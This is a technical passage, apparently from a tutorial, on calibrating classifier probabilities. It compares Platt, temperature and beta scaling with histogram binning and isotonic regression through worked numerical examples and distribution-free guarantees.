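| Platt scaling on log-odds | $\sigma(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s)+b)$ | 2 | Yes, with a = 1, b = 0 |
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s))$ | 1 | Yes, with a = 1 |
| Beta calibration | $\sigma(a\ln s-b\ln(1-s)+c)$ | 3 | Yes, with a = b = 1, c = 0 |

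When scores are already probabilities, Platt scaling can damage a classifier that needs no correction, as Kull and colleagues point out. No choice of a and b makes σ(as + b) equal to s for every s, because the sigmoid is not a straight line. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited held-out data, the best fit is σ(5.20s − 2.60), which maps 0 to 0.07, 0.25 to 0.21 and 1 to 0.93. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.027, and log loss rises from 0.500 to 0.505. The fit still satisfies the balance property and the equation for the slope.

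The damage is small in this example, but it can be worse when the scores need the opposite correction. An S-curve is steepest in the middle and pushes probabilities away from 0.5. This suits an underconfident classifier, but an overconfident one needs a map that pulls probabilities towards 0.5. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017), a longer version of their paper, shows this on a dataset of satellite images. The classifier was AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers by a weighted vote, and its scores needed an inverse S-curve. On a second dataset, of vowel sounds, naive Bayes was already quite well calibrated. Platt scaling on the probabilities made the Brier score and log loss worse on both datasets.

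Working with log-odds removes this limitation. A slope above 1 pushes probabilities away from 0.5, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it. The earlier naive Bayes classifier counted one feature twice and turned odds of four to one into sixteen to one. Platt scaling on log-odds with a = 1/2 and b = 0 undoes this error exactly, because halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, which brings sixteen back to four. Kull and colleagues give the general rule that k copies of a calibrated feature require a slope of 1/k.

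In a simulation, Silva Filho and colleagues scored the same feature x in two ways, as σ(0.01x), which was underconfident, and as σ(0.05x), which was overconfident. Platt scaling applied to these probabilities corrected the first well but did little for the second. If it were applied to the log-odds, the inputs would be 0.01x and 0.05x. The fitted slope for the second would be a fifth of the slope for the first, so the two sets of calibrated probabilities would be identical.

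Users do not always know whether they are applying the sigmoid to probabilities or to log-odds. Scikit-learn's sigmoid option takes the classifier's output, which for some classifiers is a probability. The scikit-learn guide recommends this option for small samples, or when the classifier is underconfident by similar amounts at both high and low predictions. That advice suits a sigmoid applied to probabilities but would be too restrictive for one applied to log-odds.

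**Temperature scaling** drops the intercept. Most writers set a = 1/T and call T the temperature, so a temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. With several classes, the same temperature divides every class's log-odds, so the most probable class and the accuracy do not change.

Temperature scaling has no intercept, so fitting it doesn't force the residuals to sum to zero. Suppose half of all cases have a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, while the event occurs in 10% and 50% of them respectively. The two calibrated probabilities must be equally far from 0.5, and the best choice is 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is 0.5, although the event occurs in only 30% of all cases. Platt scaling on log-odds would match both frequencies exactly, since it has two parameters for two scores. Temperature scaling suits a classifier whose confidence is wrong by a similar factor everywhere, but it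 can't correct one that overstates the probability of an event at every score.

**Beta calibration**, which Kull and colleagues proposed, adds a parameter so that the two ends of the scale can be corrected differently. They replaced the normal distributions in the derivation of the S-curve with beta distributions, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 whose densities are proportional to $s^{\alpha-1}(1-s)^{\beta-1}$. The ratio of the two classes' densities is proportional to $s^a/(1-s)^b$, where a and b are differences between their parameters. Taking logarithms gives the map in the table.

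When a = b, the first two terms combine into a times the log-odds, so Platt scaling on log-odds is a special case of this map. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the map lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.74 but barely changes a score of 0.1, which becomes 0.095. A map that treats high and low scores symmetrically cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident only about high scores.

Beta calibration can be fitted with existing software because it is a logistic regression with two inputs, ln s and −ln(1 − s). The residuals therefore again sum to zero and are uncorrelated with each input. If either coefficient, a or b, comes out negative, the map falls over part of its range, and Kull and colleagues suggest dropping that input and fitting again. Even with the added parameter, the map can take only a few smooth shapes, and estimating that parameter takes more held-out data.

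### Two overlapping uniform distributions

The line and the S-curve can also be compared exactly on Błasiok and colleagues' counterexample, in which logistic regression produced a miscalibrated S-curve although a calibrated constant was available. The scores are spread evenly from −3 to 1 for outcome 0 and from −1 to 3 for outcome 1, so c is a step function with the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Half of all cases have scores between −1 and 1, where c is 0.5, and a quarter fall on each of the other two steps.

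The outcome is uncertain only on the middle step, so the Brier score of c is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125, the lowest that any map of the classifier's score can achieve.

For the line, the overall mean score is 0. The variance within each class is 16/12 = 4/3, and the class means, −1 and 1, add a variance of 1 between them, so Var(s) = 7/3. The covariance is ½ × ½ × 2 = ½. The slope is therefore (1/2)/(7/3) = 3/14, or about 0.214, and the fitted line is

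$$p=0.5+0.214\,s .$$

This line exceeds 1 for scores above 7/3 and is negative for scores below −7/3, and one case in six falls in these two ranges. At a score of 3 it gives 1.14. Its Brier score is the variance of the outcome minus the part that the line explains, $\frac14-\frac{(1/2)^2}{7/3}=\frac17$, or about 0.143. Replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1 lowers the Brier score only to 0.142.

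For the S-curve, symmetry makes the intercept 0. The slope $a$ must satisfy $\mathbb{E}[s\,\sigma(as)]=\mathbb{E}[s\,y]$. The right side is the share of cases with outcome 1 times their average score, ½ × 1 = ½. Solving numerically gives $a = 1.447$.

Near a score of 1, this curve gives a probability of 0.81, although the event occurs in only half of the cases just below 1 and in all of the cases just above it. The curve is too high between 0 and 1 and too low above 1. Weighted by the score and the share of cases, the excess and the shortfall each total 0.027. They cancel, so the equation for the slope holds and the fitting procedure doesn't change the curve any further.

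| Map | Brier score | Log loss | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function c | 0.125 | 0.347 | 0 |
| Line | 0.143 | Undefined | 0.113 |
| S-curve | 0.147 | 0.424 | 0.118 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 |

All these figures are for unlimited data, so the second premise, that the held-out set is large enough, holds. The first premise fails because neither class contains the staircase.

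The S-curve's Brier score exceeds the best possible by 0.022, and all of that excess is calibration error. A strictly rising map is injective, so only cases with the same score receive the same probability. The frequency r among cases given a probability p is then c(s) itself, and

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-r)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}}=\mathbb{E}[(g(s)-c(s))^2].$$

Every departure from c therefore counts fully as miscalibration. The same is true of the line, whose excess is 1/7 − 1/8, or 0.018. Errors at different scores cannot cancel as they do within a bin, which is also why an injective map cannot be guaranteed to be calibrated for every distribution of scores and outcomes.

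A larger held-out set would only make the slope estimate of 1.447 more precise. Reducing the 0.022 requires a function class that includes maps closer to the staircase.

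## Histogram binning and isotonic regression: maps made of steps

Histogram binning and isotonic regression both produce step functions, in which the reported probability stays constant over a range of scores and then jumps. The user fixes these ranges in advance in histogram binning, whereas isotonic regression determines them from the held-out outcomes, under the constraint that the probability never falls as the score rises.

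### The best value for a bin

Suppose a bin contains n held-out cases, m of them with outcome 1, and the map assigns the same value v to all of them. Their average loss equals the expected loss from predicting v for an event with probability m/n. The expected value of a proper loss, such as squared loss or log loss, is lowest when the prediction equals the probability, so the best v is m/n, the observed frequency of the event in the bin.

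Each bin has its own value, so we can fit the bins separately. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the same fit as minimising a version of the expected calibration error, since setting each bin's value to its observed frequency leaves no gap between the two.

### Where to put the bins

Equal-width bins divide the range of scores into intervals of the same length, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-count bins each contain the same number of held-out cases, like the ten groups that Zadrozny and Elkan made from the charity's donors. The two schemes differ most when the scores are unevenly spread.

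Suppose an overconfident classifier scores 1,000 held-out cases. It gives 450 of them a score below 0.1, another 450 a score above 0.9, and spreads the other 100 evenly in between. With ten equal-width bins, the eight middle bins have 12 or 13 cases each. If the event's true frequency in such a bin is 0.5, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.14, so the fitted value could easily be 0.35 or 0.65. Ten equal-count bins have 100 cases each, which reduces the standard error to 0.05. But the 100 middle cases then fall into only two bins, one of which stretches from just below 0.1 to about 0.5, and every case in that range gets the same probability.

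Equal-width bins can also be empty. In Silva Filho and colleagues' simulation, the underconfident classifier gave no scores near 0 or 1, so ten bins yielded fewer than ten probabilities. An empty bin has no observed frequency, so the user has to choose a value for it; Angelopoulos and colleagues use 1/2.

Small changes to the bins can change the map a great deal. The frequencies plotted in a reliability diagram are also the values that histogram binning would report. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew such diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. The diagrams looked very different with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The one with 10 bins had a sharp spike near a forecast of 0.25, which the paper treats as an artefact of a sparsely filled bin.

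### How many bins

More bins let the map follow the true calibration function c(s) more closely, but each bin then has fewer cases from which to estimate its frequency. A simple case shows how these two effects balance. Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and happen to be calibrated already, so that c(s) = s, and we use K bins with n/K cases in each. The average squared distance between the fitted map and c is approximately

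$$\frac{1}{12K^2}+\frac{K}{6n}.$$

The first term is the variance of the score within a bin of width 1/K. The second is the sampling error of a bin's frequency, where c(1 − c) averages 1/6 and each bin has n/K cases. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives $K=n^{1/3}$. For 1,000 cases the best number of bins is therefore ten, which gives an average squared distance of 0.0025. Two bins would give 0.021 and a hundred bins 0.017.

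Dimitriadis and colleagues show that for a smooth, rising c, the best number of equal-count bins grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, so eight times as many cases justify only twice as many bins. Only the constant of proportionality depends on the slope of c and on how uncertain the outcomes are. With a fixed number of bins, the map never converges to c, however large the held-out set becomes.

Calibration alone would not justify using many bins. The first term is a loss of refinement, which comes from giving different scores the same probability. Only the second term is calibration error, and it is smallest with a single bin, which assigns everyone the base rate.

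### Isotonic regression

*Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) lists three limitations of equal-count binning. The map can report only K different probabilities, the boundaries are fixed, and the best K is uncertain. Isotonic regression removes the last two by choosing the boundaries and their number from the data. With the held-out cases sorted so that $s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_n$, it solves

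$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_n .$$

Isotonic regression assigns equal probabilities to cases with equal scores. Otherwise, it uses only the order of the scores. Replacing every score with its log-odds therefore leaves the fitted probabilities unchanged, whereas in Platt scaling it changes the set of available maps.

The standard algorithm for this problem is pool-adjacent-violators (PAV), which Ayer and colleagues published in 1955. It starts with each case in its own block and uses the case's outcome as the block's level. Whenever a block has a higher level than the next block up, the algorithm merges the two and sets the new level to the frequency of the event in the merged block. It stops when no such pair remains.

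Take ten held-out cases:

| Score | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outcomes fall from 1 to 0 in three places. Removing these falls takes five merges.

| Blocks merged | Levels before | Level after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 and 0.25 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.12–0.25 and 0.33 | 1/2, 0 | 1/3 |
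| 0.41 and 0.55 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.74 and 0.88 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.62 and 0.74–0.88 | 1, 1/2 | 2/3 |

The second and fifth merges are necessary because the preceding merge created a new violation. The final map has five levels.

| Scores | Outcomes | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12, 0.25, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.41, 0.55 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.62, 0.74, 0.88 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
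| 0.97 | 1 | 1 |

The order of the merges doesn't affect the result. Each merge reduces the number of blocks by one, so n cases require at most n − 1 merges. Once the cases are sorted, an efficient program takes time proportional to n.

The fit defines probabilities only at the held-out scores. For a new score of 0.37, which lies halfway between the second and third blocks, a program can use the level of the nearest block or interpolate between 1/3 and 1/2. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the interpolating version.

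Dimitriadis and colleagues also applied PAV to the Niamey forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The forecasts come from an ensemble of 52 simulations, so the raw probabilities are multiples of 1/52. PAV assigned 0.125 to forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52, and 0.481 to those from 21/52 to 42/52. The raw forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always reporting the base rate. After recalibration on the same 86 days, the score was 0.200.

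### What a low loss on ten cases is worth

On the ten cases, isotonic regression lowers the Brier score from 0.259 to 0.183. Histogram binning with five bins of two cases each lowers it further, to 0.15. The bins assign probabilities of 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1 and 1/2, so a case with a score of 0.74 gets a probability of 1 and a case with a score of 0.97 gets 1/2. Isotonic regression can't produce this map, because the map's values fall twice as the score rises.

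Suppose that the raw scores were already calibrated, which the ten outcomes do not rule out, and that new cases have the same ten scores, equally often. A map's expected Brier score on new cases is then 0.161, which is due to the uncertainty of the outcomes, plus the average squared difference between the map's outputs and the raw scores.

| Map | Brier score on the ten cases | Expected Brier score on new cases |
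|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.259 | 0.161 |
| Two bins | 0.240 | 0.208 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.183 | 0.173 |
| Five bins | 0.150 | 0.272 |
| Ten bins | 0 | 0.420 |

Equal-width and equal-count bins coincide here because the scores are spread fairly evenly. The map with ten bins reproduces the held-out outcomes, so it has the lowest loss on those cases and the highest on new ones. The raw scores have the highest loss on the held-out cases and the lowest on new ones. Every calibration map in this example increases the loss on new cases, because ten held-out cases are too few for the second premise to hold. Isotonic regression increases it least, because the order constraint stops it from following most of the accidental ups and downs in the outcomes.

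*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* reports the same contrast on real data. It calibrated a logistic regression for two classes of Covertype, a standard dataset on forest cover. One method built an isotonic fit by adding bins one at a time, and the other added bins without an order constraint. As the number of bins grew, the unconstrained method overfitted the held-out set and its log loss on test data rose. The isotonic fit stopped adding bins at about its lowest test loss, which was lower than the unconstrained method's and took fewer bins to reach.

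Dimitriadis and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulations with a calibrated forecaster. They compared isotonic regression against binning with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, and against three rules that add equal-count bins as the sample grows. Isotonic regression had the smallest average squared error at every sample size. The true function always rose in these simulations, so the order constraint was correct.

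An isotonic fit can assign probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 at its ends. If the lowest-scoring held-out case has outcome 0, PAV does not merge it with any case that has outcome 1, so the first level is exactly 0. Likewise, the last level is exactly 1 if the highest-scoring case has outcome 1. Both are likely when the classifier ranks well. In the example, the predicted probability of 0 at a score of 0.05 is based on a single case. If the true frequency there is 5%, the expected log loss on new cases is infinite.

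A common remedy is to clip the map, replacing 0 with a small number ε and 1 with 1 − ε. The choice of ε then determines the log loss when an event given the lowest probability occurs. With ε = 0.001, that loss is 6.9. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* instead uses Laplace smoothing, which adds imaginary cases to each block before calculating its frequency. Adding one case of each outcome would change the five levels of the example to 1/3, 2/5, 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3. Platt used the same formula to soften the targets of the S-curve. But smoothing the blocks after the fit can put them out of order. A block with a single case of outcome 0 would get 1/3, while a higher block with one event in ten cases would get 1/6.

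Isotonic regression remains in regular use despite the risk of overfitting. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes a procedure for evaluating prediction sets that needs calibrated probabilities. It uses isotonic regression rather than Platt scaling or temperature scaling because isotonic regression is more flexible, and it fits the map by a form of cross-validation to limit overfitting when data are scarce.

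### Every level is its block's average

In the example, each fitted probability equals the frequency of the event in its block. This is true of every isotonic fit, and the proof does not depend on the algorithm.

Consider all held-out cases that share a fitted level v. The levels just below and just above differ from v, so we can move v a little in either direction without breaking the order. Since the fit minimises the squared loss, neither move can lower it. The derivative with respect to v must therefore be zero:

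$$-2\sum_{i\in\text{block}}(y_i-v)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{1}{n_{\text{block}}}\sum_{i\in\text{block}}y_i .$$

The limits 0 and 1 do not affect this argument, because an average of zeros and ones always lies between them.

Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) call this property level-set averaging in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*. Histogram binning has it too, because if several bins have the same frequency, like the three bins with a value of 1/2 in the five-bin map, their combined cases also have that frequency.

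The event occurs in exactly a fraction v of the held-out cases with level v, so no further map can lower a proper loss on the held-out cases. Isotonic regression and histogram binning therefore fully pass Błasiok and colleagues' test for calibration on these cases, while linear calibration and Platt scaling generally do not.

The five-bin map still has a lower loss than the isotonic map on the same ten cases. It separates cases that share an isotonic level, which no relabelling of the levels can do.

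*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) likewise proves that isotonic regression has no calibration error on the data used to fit it. Taken alone, this is weak evidence of calibration, because the map with ten bins has the same property: it assigns 1 to cases where the event occurred and 0 to the rest. Calibration on new cases depends on how many held-out cases support each level. Ten cases can produce at most five isotonic levels, the number in the example, and the maximum grows more slowly than the number of cases.

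### One fit for every proper loss

With Platt scaling, minimising squared loss instead of log loss generally gives a different S-curve. When a curve with two parameters can't match the frequencies everywhere, the loss determines which errors count most. Isotonic regression gives the same map for every proper loss. Brümmer and du Preez (2013) proved this in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* by showing that each step of the algorithm is correct for every such loss.

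Their proof starts with how a proper loss changes as the reported probability moves. If the event has frequency r in a block, changing the report from q to a higher value q′ changes the average loss by

$$\int_q^{q'}(t-r)\,w(t)\,dt ,$$

where the weight w(t) is never negative and depends on the loss. For squared loss w(t) = 2, and for log loss $w(t)=\frac{1}{t(1-t)}$. The integrand is negative or zero below r, and positive or zero above it. So the loss never rises as the report moves towards r from either side, whatever the weight.

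Suppose two neighbouring blocks have frequencies a and b, and the lower-scoring block has the higher frequency, so a > b. Suppose also that the best non-decreasing fit within each block is a constant. For the fit across both blocks to be non-decreasing, there must be a value α such that the fitted values are at most α in the first block and at least α in the second. There are three cases.

- If α lies between b and a, the first block must stay below its own frequency, so its loss is lowest when it moves up to α. The second block's loss is lowest when it moves down to α. Both blocks end up at α.
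- If α is below b, the second block can stay at b. Raising the first block from α to b doesn't increase its loss, so both blocks end up at b.
- If α is above a, the same reasoning in reverse puts both blocks at a.

In every case, some common value for the two blocks does at least as well as any other arrangement, and the best common value is the frequency in the merged block. Splitting the first block cannot help. Any group of cases at its lower end has a frequency of at least a, because otherwise a constant would not have been the block's best fit, so these cases also gain from moving up. By the same reasoning, any group of cases at the upper end of the second block gains from moving down.

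The algorithm starts with single cases, for which a constant is trivially best, and every merge preserves this property. When it stops, each block, taken alone, has the lowest loss a non-decreasing map can give it. The levels are also in the right order, so no other non-decreasing map can have a lower total loss. The argument depends only on the frequencies, so it holds for any proper loss.

The 1955 paper proved this result for log loss, and later work covered the Brier score and other convex losses. Brümmer and du Preez extended it to non-convex losses. An important example is the loss from decisions made at a fixed threshold, which jumps when the reported probability crosses that threshold.

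Suppose the penalty is 4 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, so the right threshold is 0.8. In the ten-case example, the raw scores above 0.8 are 0.88, where the event did not occur, and 0.97, where it did. This gives one false alarm and four misses, for a total penalty of 8. The isotonic map exceeds 0.8 only at a raw score of 0.97, which avoids the false alarm and halves the total penalty to 4.

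The result holds only for the cases used in the fit. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) makes this point about a speaker-recognition evaluation in which PAV used the true labels of the evaluation data, while the competing methods used separate development data. If PAV had also been fitted to the development data, it would no longer have been optimal for the evaluation. In their speaker-recognition work, Brümmer and du Preez calibrate with strictly increasing parametric curves and use PAV to measure how much worse those curves perform than the best non-decreasing map on the test data.

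### The ROC curve

PAV also has a geometric interpretation in terms of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well scores rank cases. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of events with scores above it against the share of non-events with scores above it. A good ranking gives a curve that rises steeply at first, because the highest scores belong mostly to events.

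The ten-case example has five events and five non-events, so as the threshold falls from the highest score, the ROC curve moves up by 0.2 for each event and right by 0.2 for each non-event. The non-event at 0.88 comes before the events at 0.74 and 0.62, which makes a dent in the curve. PAV gives these three cases the same probability, so a threshold can no longer separate them, and a straight line replaces the dent.

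Because the two classes are equally common here, the slope of each straight segment is the number of events in the block divided by the number of non-events, which is the odds of the fitted probability. From the highest block to the lowest, the slopes are infinite, 2, 1, 1/2 and 0. Isotonic levels never rise as the score falls, so the slopes never increase from left to right and the new curve has no dents. It is the lowest curve without dents that lies on or above the original.

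*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* gives a general proof. It plots the running total of events against the running total of cases, starting from the lowest score. The isotonic levels are the slopes of the highest convex curve that lies on or below these points. In the example, this curve has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 1), (6, 2), (9, 4) and (10, 5), and its slopes are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. Rescaling and flipping the axes turns this plot into the ROC curve.

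Machine learning researchers call the result the convex hull of the ROC curve. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) points out that the curve is concave in the usual mathematical sense, and credits the link with PAV to papers from 2002 and 2007.

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. In the example it rises from 0.68 to 0.78. The gain comes from merging cases whose outcomes were in the wrong order, and it may not carry over to new data. If the raw scores were calibrated, an event is more likely at a score of 0.88 than at 0.62, and the merge discards that information.

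Brümmer and du Preez respond to the concern about lost information by noting that a slight upward tilt on each flat step would keep every score distinct while changing the loss by an arbitrarily small amount. The tilt restores the original ranking within a block but not the differences in probability, because the reported values remain almost equal.

### When the true frequency falls

With unlimited data, isotonic regression recovers c exactly if c never falls as the score rises. This includes the staircase from the two overlapping uniform distributions, which neither the line nor the S-curve could match. The first premise can still fail if c falls somewhere.

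Suppose three equally spaced scores are equally common and the true frequencies are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The frequency falls from the middle score to the highest, so isotonic regression merges the two and assigns both their average, 0.5. Linear calibration fits a line to the frequencies and gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Platt scaling gives almost the same values.

| | True function c | Isotonic regression | Linear calibration |
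|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Middle score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Highest score | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calibration error (squared) | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Refinement error | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.233 |

The isotonic probabilities are calibrated even though the map is wrong at two of the three scores. Half of the cases given 0.5 come from the score with a frequency of 0.6 and half from the one with 0.4, so the event occurs in half of them. Merging these two scores increases only the refinement error. Linear calibration and Platt scaling keep the three scores distinct, so their refinement error stays at the minimum, but they are miscalibrated because every probability they report is wrong.

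The loss of refinement can change a user's decisions. Someone who should act whenever the probability exceeds 0.55 would act at the middle score if they knew c, but would never act if they used the isotonic probabilities. Histogram binning with one bin per score would recover all three frequencies, because it allows the probability to fall as the score rises. But with few held-out cases, it would also reproduce falls that are due to chance.

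*Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* proposes a compromise. Instead of forbidding falls, it adds a penalty of λ times the size of each fall:

$$\min_{p}\ \frac12\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\sum_i \max(p_i-p_{i+1},\,0).$$

The solution equals the observed outcomes when λ = 0 and the isotonic fit when λ is large enough. For the three true frequencies, a penalty of λ = 0.05 gives 0.2, 0.55 and 0.45, and from λ = 0.1 onwards the last two values are both 0.5. The method averages the fits for all values of λ, giving more weight to those that match the data well with few blocks.

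Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency of the event does not fall as the score rises. If c rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6, the method can fit it exactly, although many non-events will score higher than some events. The paper therefore overstates the assumption when it argues that requiring a non-decreasing map amounts, in the limit, to assuming that the classifier ranks every event above every non-event.

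### Centred isotonic regression

Steps poorly describe a true frequency that rises smoothly. In the ten-case example, isotonic regression gives scores of 0.12 and 0.33 the same probability, 1/3, but gives a score of 0.41 a probability of 1/2. In *Centered Isotonic Regression*, Oron and Flournoy (2017) developed a smoother version for medical studies that estimate how the response to a drug depends on the dose.

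Their method finds the same blocks and levels as PAV, except that it also merges neighbouring blocks with equal levels strictly between 0 and 1. It then replaces each block with a point at the block's average score and joins these points with straight lines. If a merged block lies at either end of the range, it adds a flat stretch to cover the remaining scores.

In the example, the second block has an average score of 0.233, the third 0.48 and the fourth 0.747. The map therefore passes through (0.05, 0), (0.233, 1/3), (0.48, 1/2), (0.747, 2/3) and (0.97, 1). It now maps a score of 0.12 to 0.13 and a score of 0.33 to 0.40, whereas isotonic regression mapped both to 1/3.

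On the ten held-out cases, the centred map has a Brier score of 0.267, well above the 0.183 for isotonic regression and slightly above that of the raw scores. But if the raw scores are calibrated, the centred map's expected Brier score on new cases is 0.164, compared with 0.173 for isotonic regression and a minimum of 0.161. The centred map has a higher loss than isotonic regression on the held-out cases because it follows their outcomes less closely.

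Oron and Flournoy tested the method in simulations with five doses and 20, 40 or 80 patients. For two families of smooth response curves, the centred method had about half the mean squared error of ordinary isotonic regression whenever the two estimates differed. Ordinary isotonic regression did better on a third family, which they had built to resemble staircases. With 80 patients, the centred method's error on these curves was more than twice as large. The size of the gain may not carry over to calibration, because a classifier may give every case a different score, whereas the simulations used only a few fixed doses.

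Smoothing also means that the map no longer assigns each block its average. The centred map rises strictly between its end points, so different scores stay distinct there, and any difference between the map and c counts as calibration error, as it does for the line and the S-curve.

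## What can be guaranteed on new data

Histogram binning and isotonic regression are perfectly calibrated on the held-out cases, but not necessarily on new ones. For new cases, mathematical bounds limit how far both methods' probabilities can be from the true frequencies. Platt scaling has no such bound unless we assume something about the data.

### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

A guarantee is distribution-free if it assumes only that the held-out cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, define such a guarantee for calibration. For a chosen error ε and failure rate α, it requires

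$$\Pr\bigl(\,|\mathbb{E}[y\mid p]-p|\le\varepsilon\,\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\qquad\text{for every distribution.}$$

Here p is the probability that the fitted map gives a new case, and both the held-out set and the new case are random. If ε and α are both 0.1, p is within 0.1 of the true frequency at least 90% of the time. A method is asymptotically calibrated if, for some α below 0.5, ε can shrink to 0 as the held-out set grows.

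Reporting the base rate for every case easily meets this standard. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent outcomes differs from its expected value by more than ε with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 150 held-out cases and ε = 0.1, this bound is just under 10%. Keeping a guarantee is harder when different cases get different probabilities.

### Why injective maps have no such guarantee

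Gupta and colleagues proved that no method whose maps are always injective can be asymptotically calibrated for every distribution. This rules out Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration. It also rules out linear calibration, unless the slope is 0 or the user clips the line at 0 and 1.

Suppose an injective method had a guarantee with error ε. Its map g never merges scores, so $\mathbb{E}[y\mid p]$ equals c(s). The interval from g(s) − ε to g(s) + ε would then contain c(s) with probability at least 1 − α, so the method would provide a confidence interval for the frequency of the event at a single score.

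Such an interval cannot be short if the scores vary continuously. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove results of this kind by replacing the distribution with a very long list of cases. Suppose the event's frequency is 0.5 at every score. Draw a billion cases, record their scores and outcomes, and treat this list as the whole population. If we draw 1,000 held-out cases and one new case from the list, the chance of drawing some case twice is about 0.0005. The sample is therefore almost impossible to distinguish from one drawn from the original distribution.

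In the list, however, each score belongs to only one case, so c(s) is that case's outcome, 0 or 1, instead of 0.5. A distribution-free interval must work for the list as well, so it must usually contain the new case's outcome. That outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the held-out cases give no information about which. An interval narrower than 1 cannot contain both values, so it contains the outcome only about half the time, which is not often enough for any α below 0.5.

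More held-out cases do not help, because the list can always be longer. Gupta and colleagues state the result with a smaller constant, showing that for some distribution the average width of the interval is at least 0.5 − α for every n. With α = 0.1, ε therefore cannot fall below 0.2.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for the expected calibration error (ECE), the restriction also affects what a method must do on well-behaved data. In the example with two overlapping uniform distributions, c(s)(1 − c(s)) averages 0.125. Suppose a method guarantees, for every distribution, an ECE below 0.125 with probability 1 − δ. Then, with at least that probability, the map it returns in this example must merge some scores.

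The theorem does not show that Platt scaling works badly in practice. In the list, the frequency jumps between 0 and 1 from one score to the next, which few users would expect of a real classifier. If instead the scores of two equally common classes are normally distributed with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, then c is exactly an S-curve. With 1,000 held-out cases, the average ECE is then about 0.011 for Platt scaling and about 0.024 for histogram binning with ten equal-count bins. Platt scaling does better because it estimates two numbers from all the cases, while histogram binning estimates each bin's value from only 100.

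This advantage depends on the shape of c, so a user who doesn't know that shape cannot tell whether their data are closer to this example or to the overlapping uniform distributions, where the S-curve stayed miscalibrated.

### A bound for histogram binning

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved a bound for K equal-count bins. With probability at least 1 − α, every reported probability is within

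$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2\left(\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1\right)}}$$

of the true frequency among the cases that receive it. The brackets around n/K mean rounding down. The formula comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each bin with a failure rate of α/K, so that the failure rates of all K bins add up to at most α.

For 1,000 cases, ten bins and α = 0.1, ε = √(ln 200 / (2 × 99)) = √(5.30 / 198) = 0.164. Gupta and Ramdas also proved two less demanding bounds for a version of the method that breaks ties with a tiny amount of random noise.

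| What the bound covers (n = 1,000, K = 10) | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reported probabilities at once, 90% of the time | $\sqrt{\ln(2K/\alpha)/198}$ | 0.164 |
| The probability given to one new case, 90% of the time | $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/198}$ | 0.123 |
| ECE, averaged over possible held-out sets | $\sqrt{K/(2n)}$ | 0.071 |

These values are for the worst possible distribution, and the average ECE of 0.024 in the normal example is about a third of the bound. Even so, an error of 0.164 is too large for many decisions. For example, the charity that wrote to past donors had to know whether a probability exceeded 0.068. A held-out set of 95,412 records, the size of its training set, would reduce ε to 0.017.

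Fewer bins give a tighter bound but also fewer distinct probabilities. Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000.

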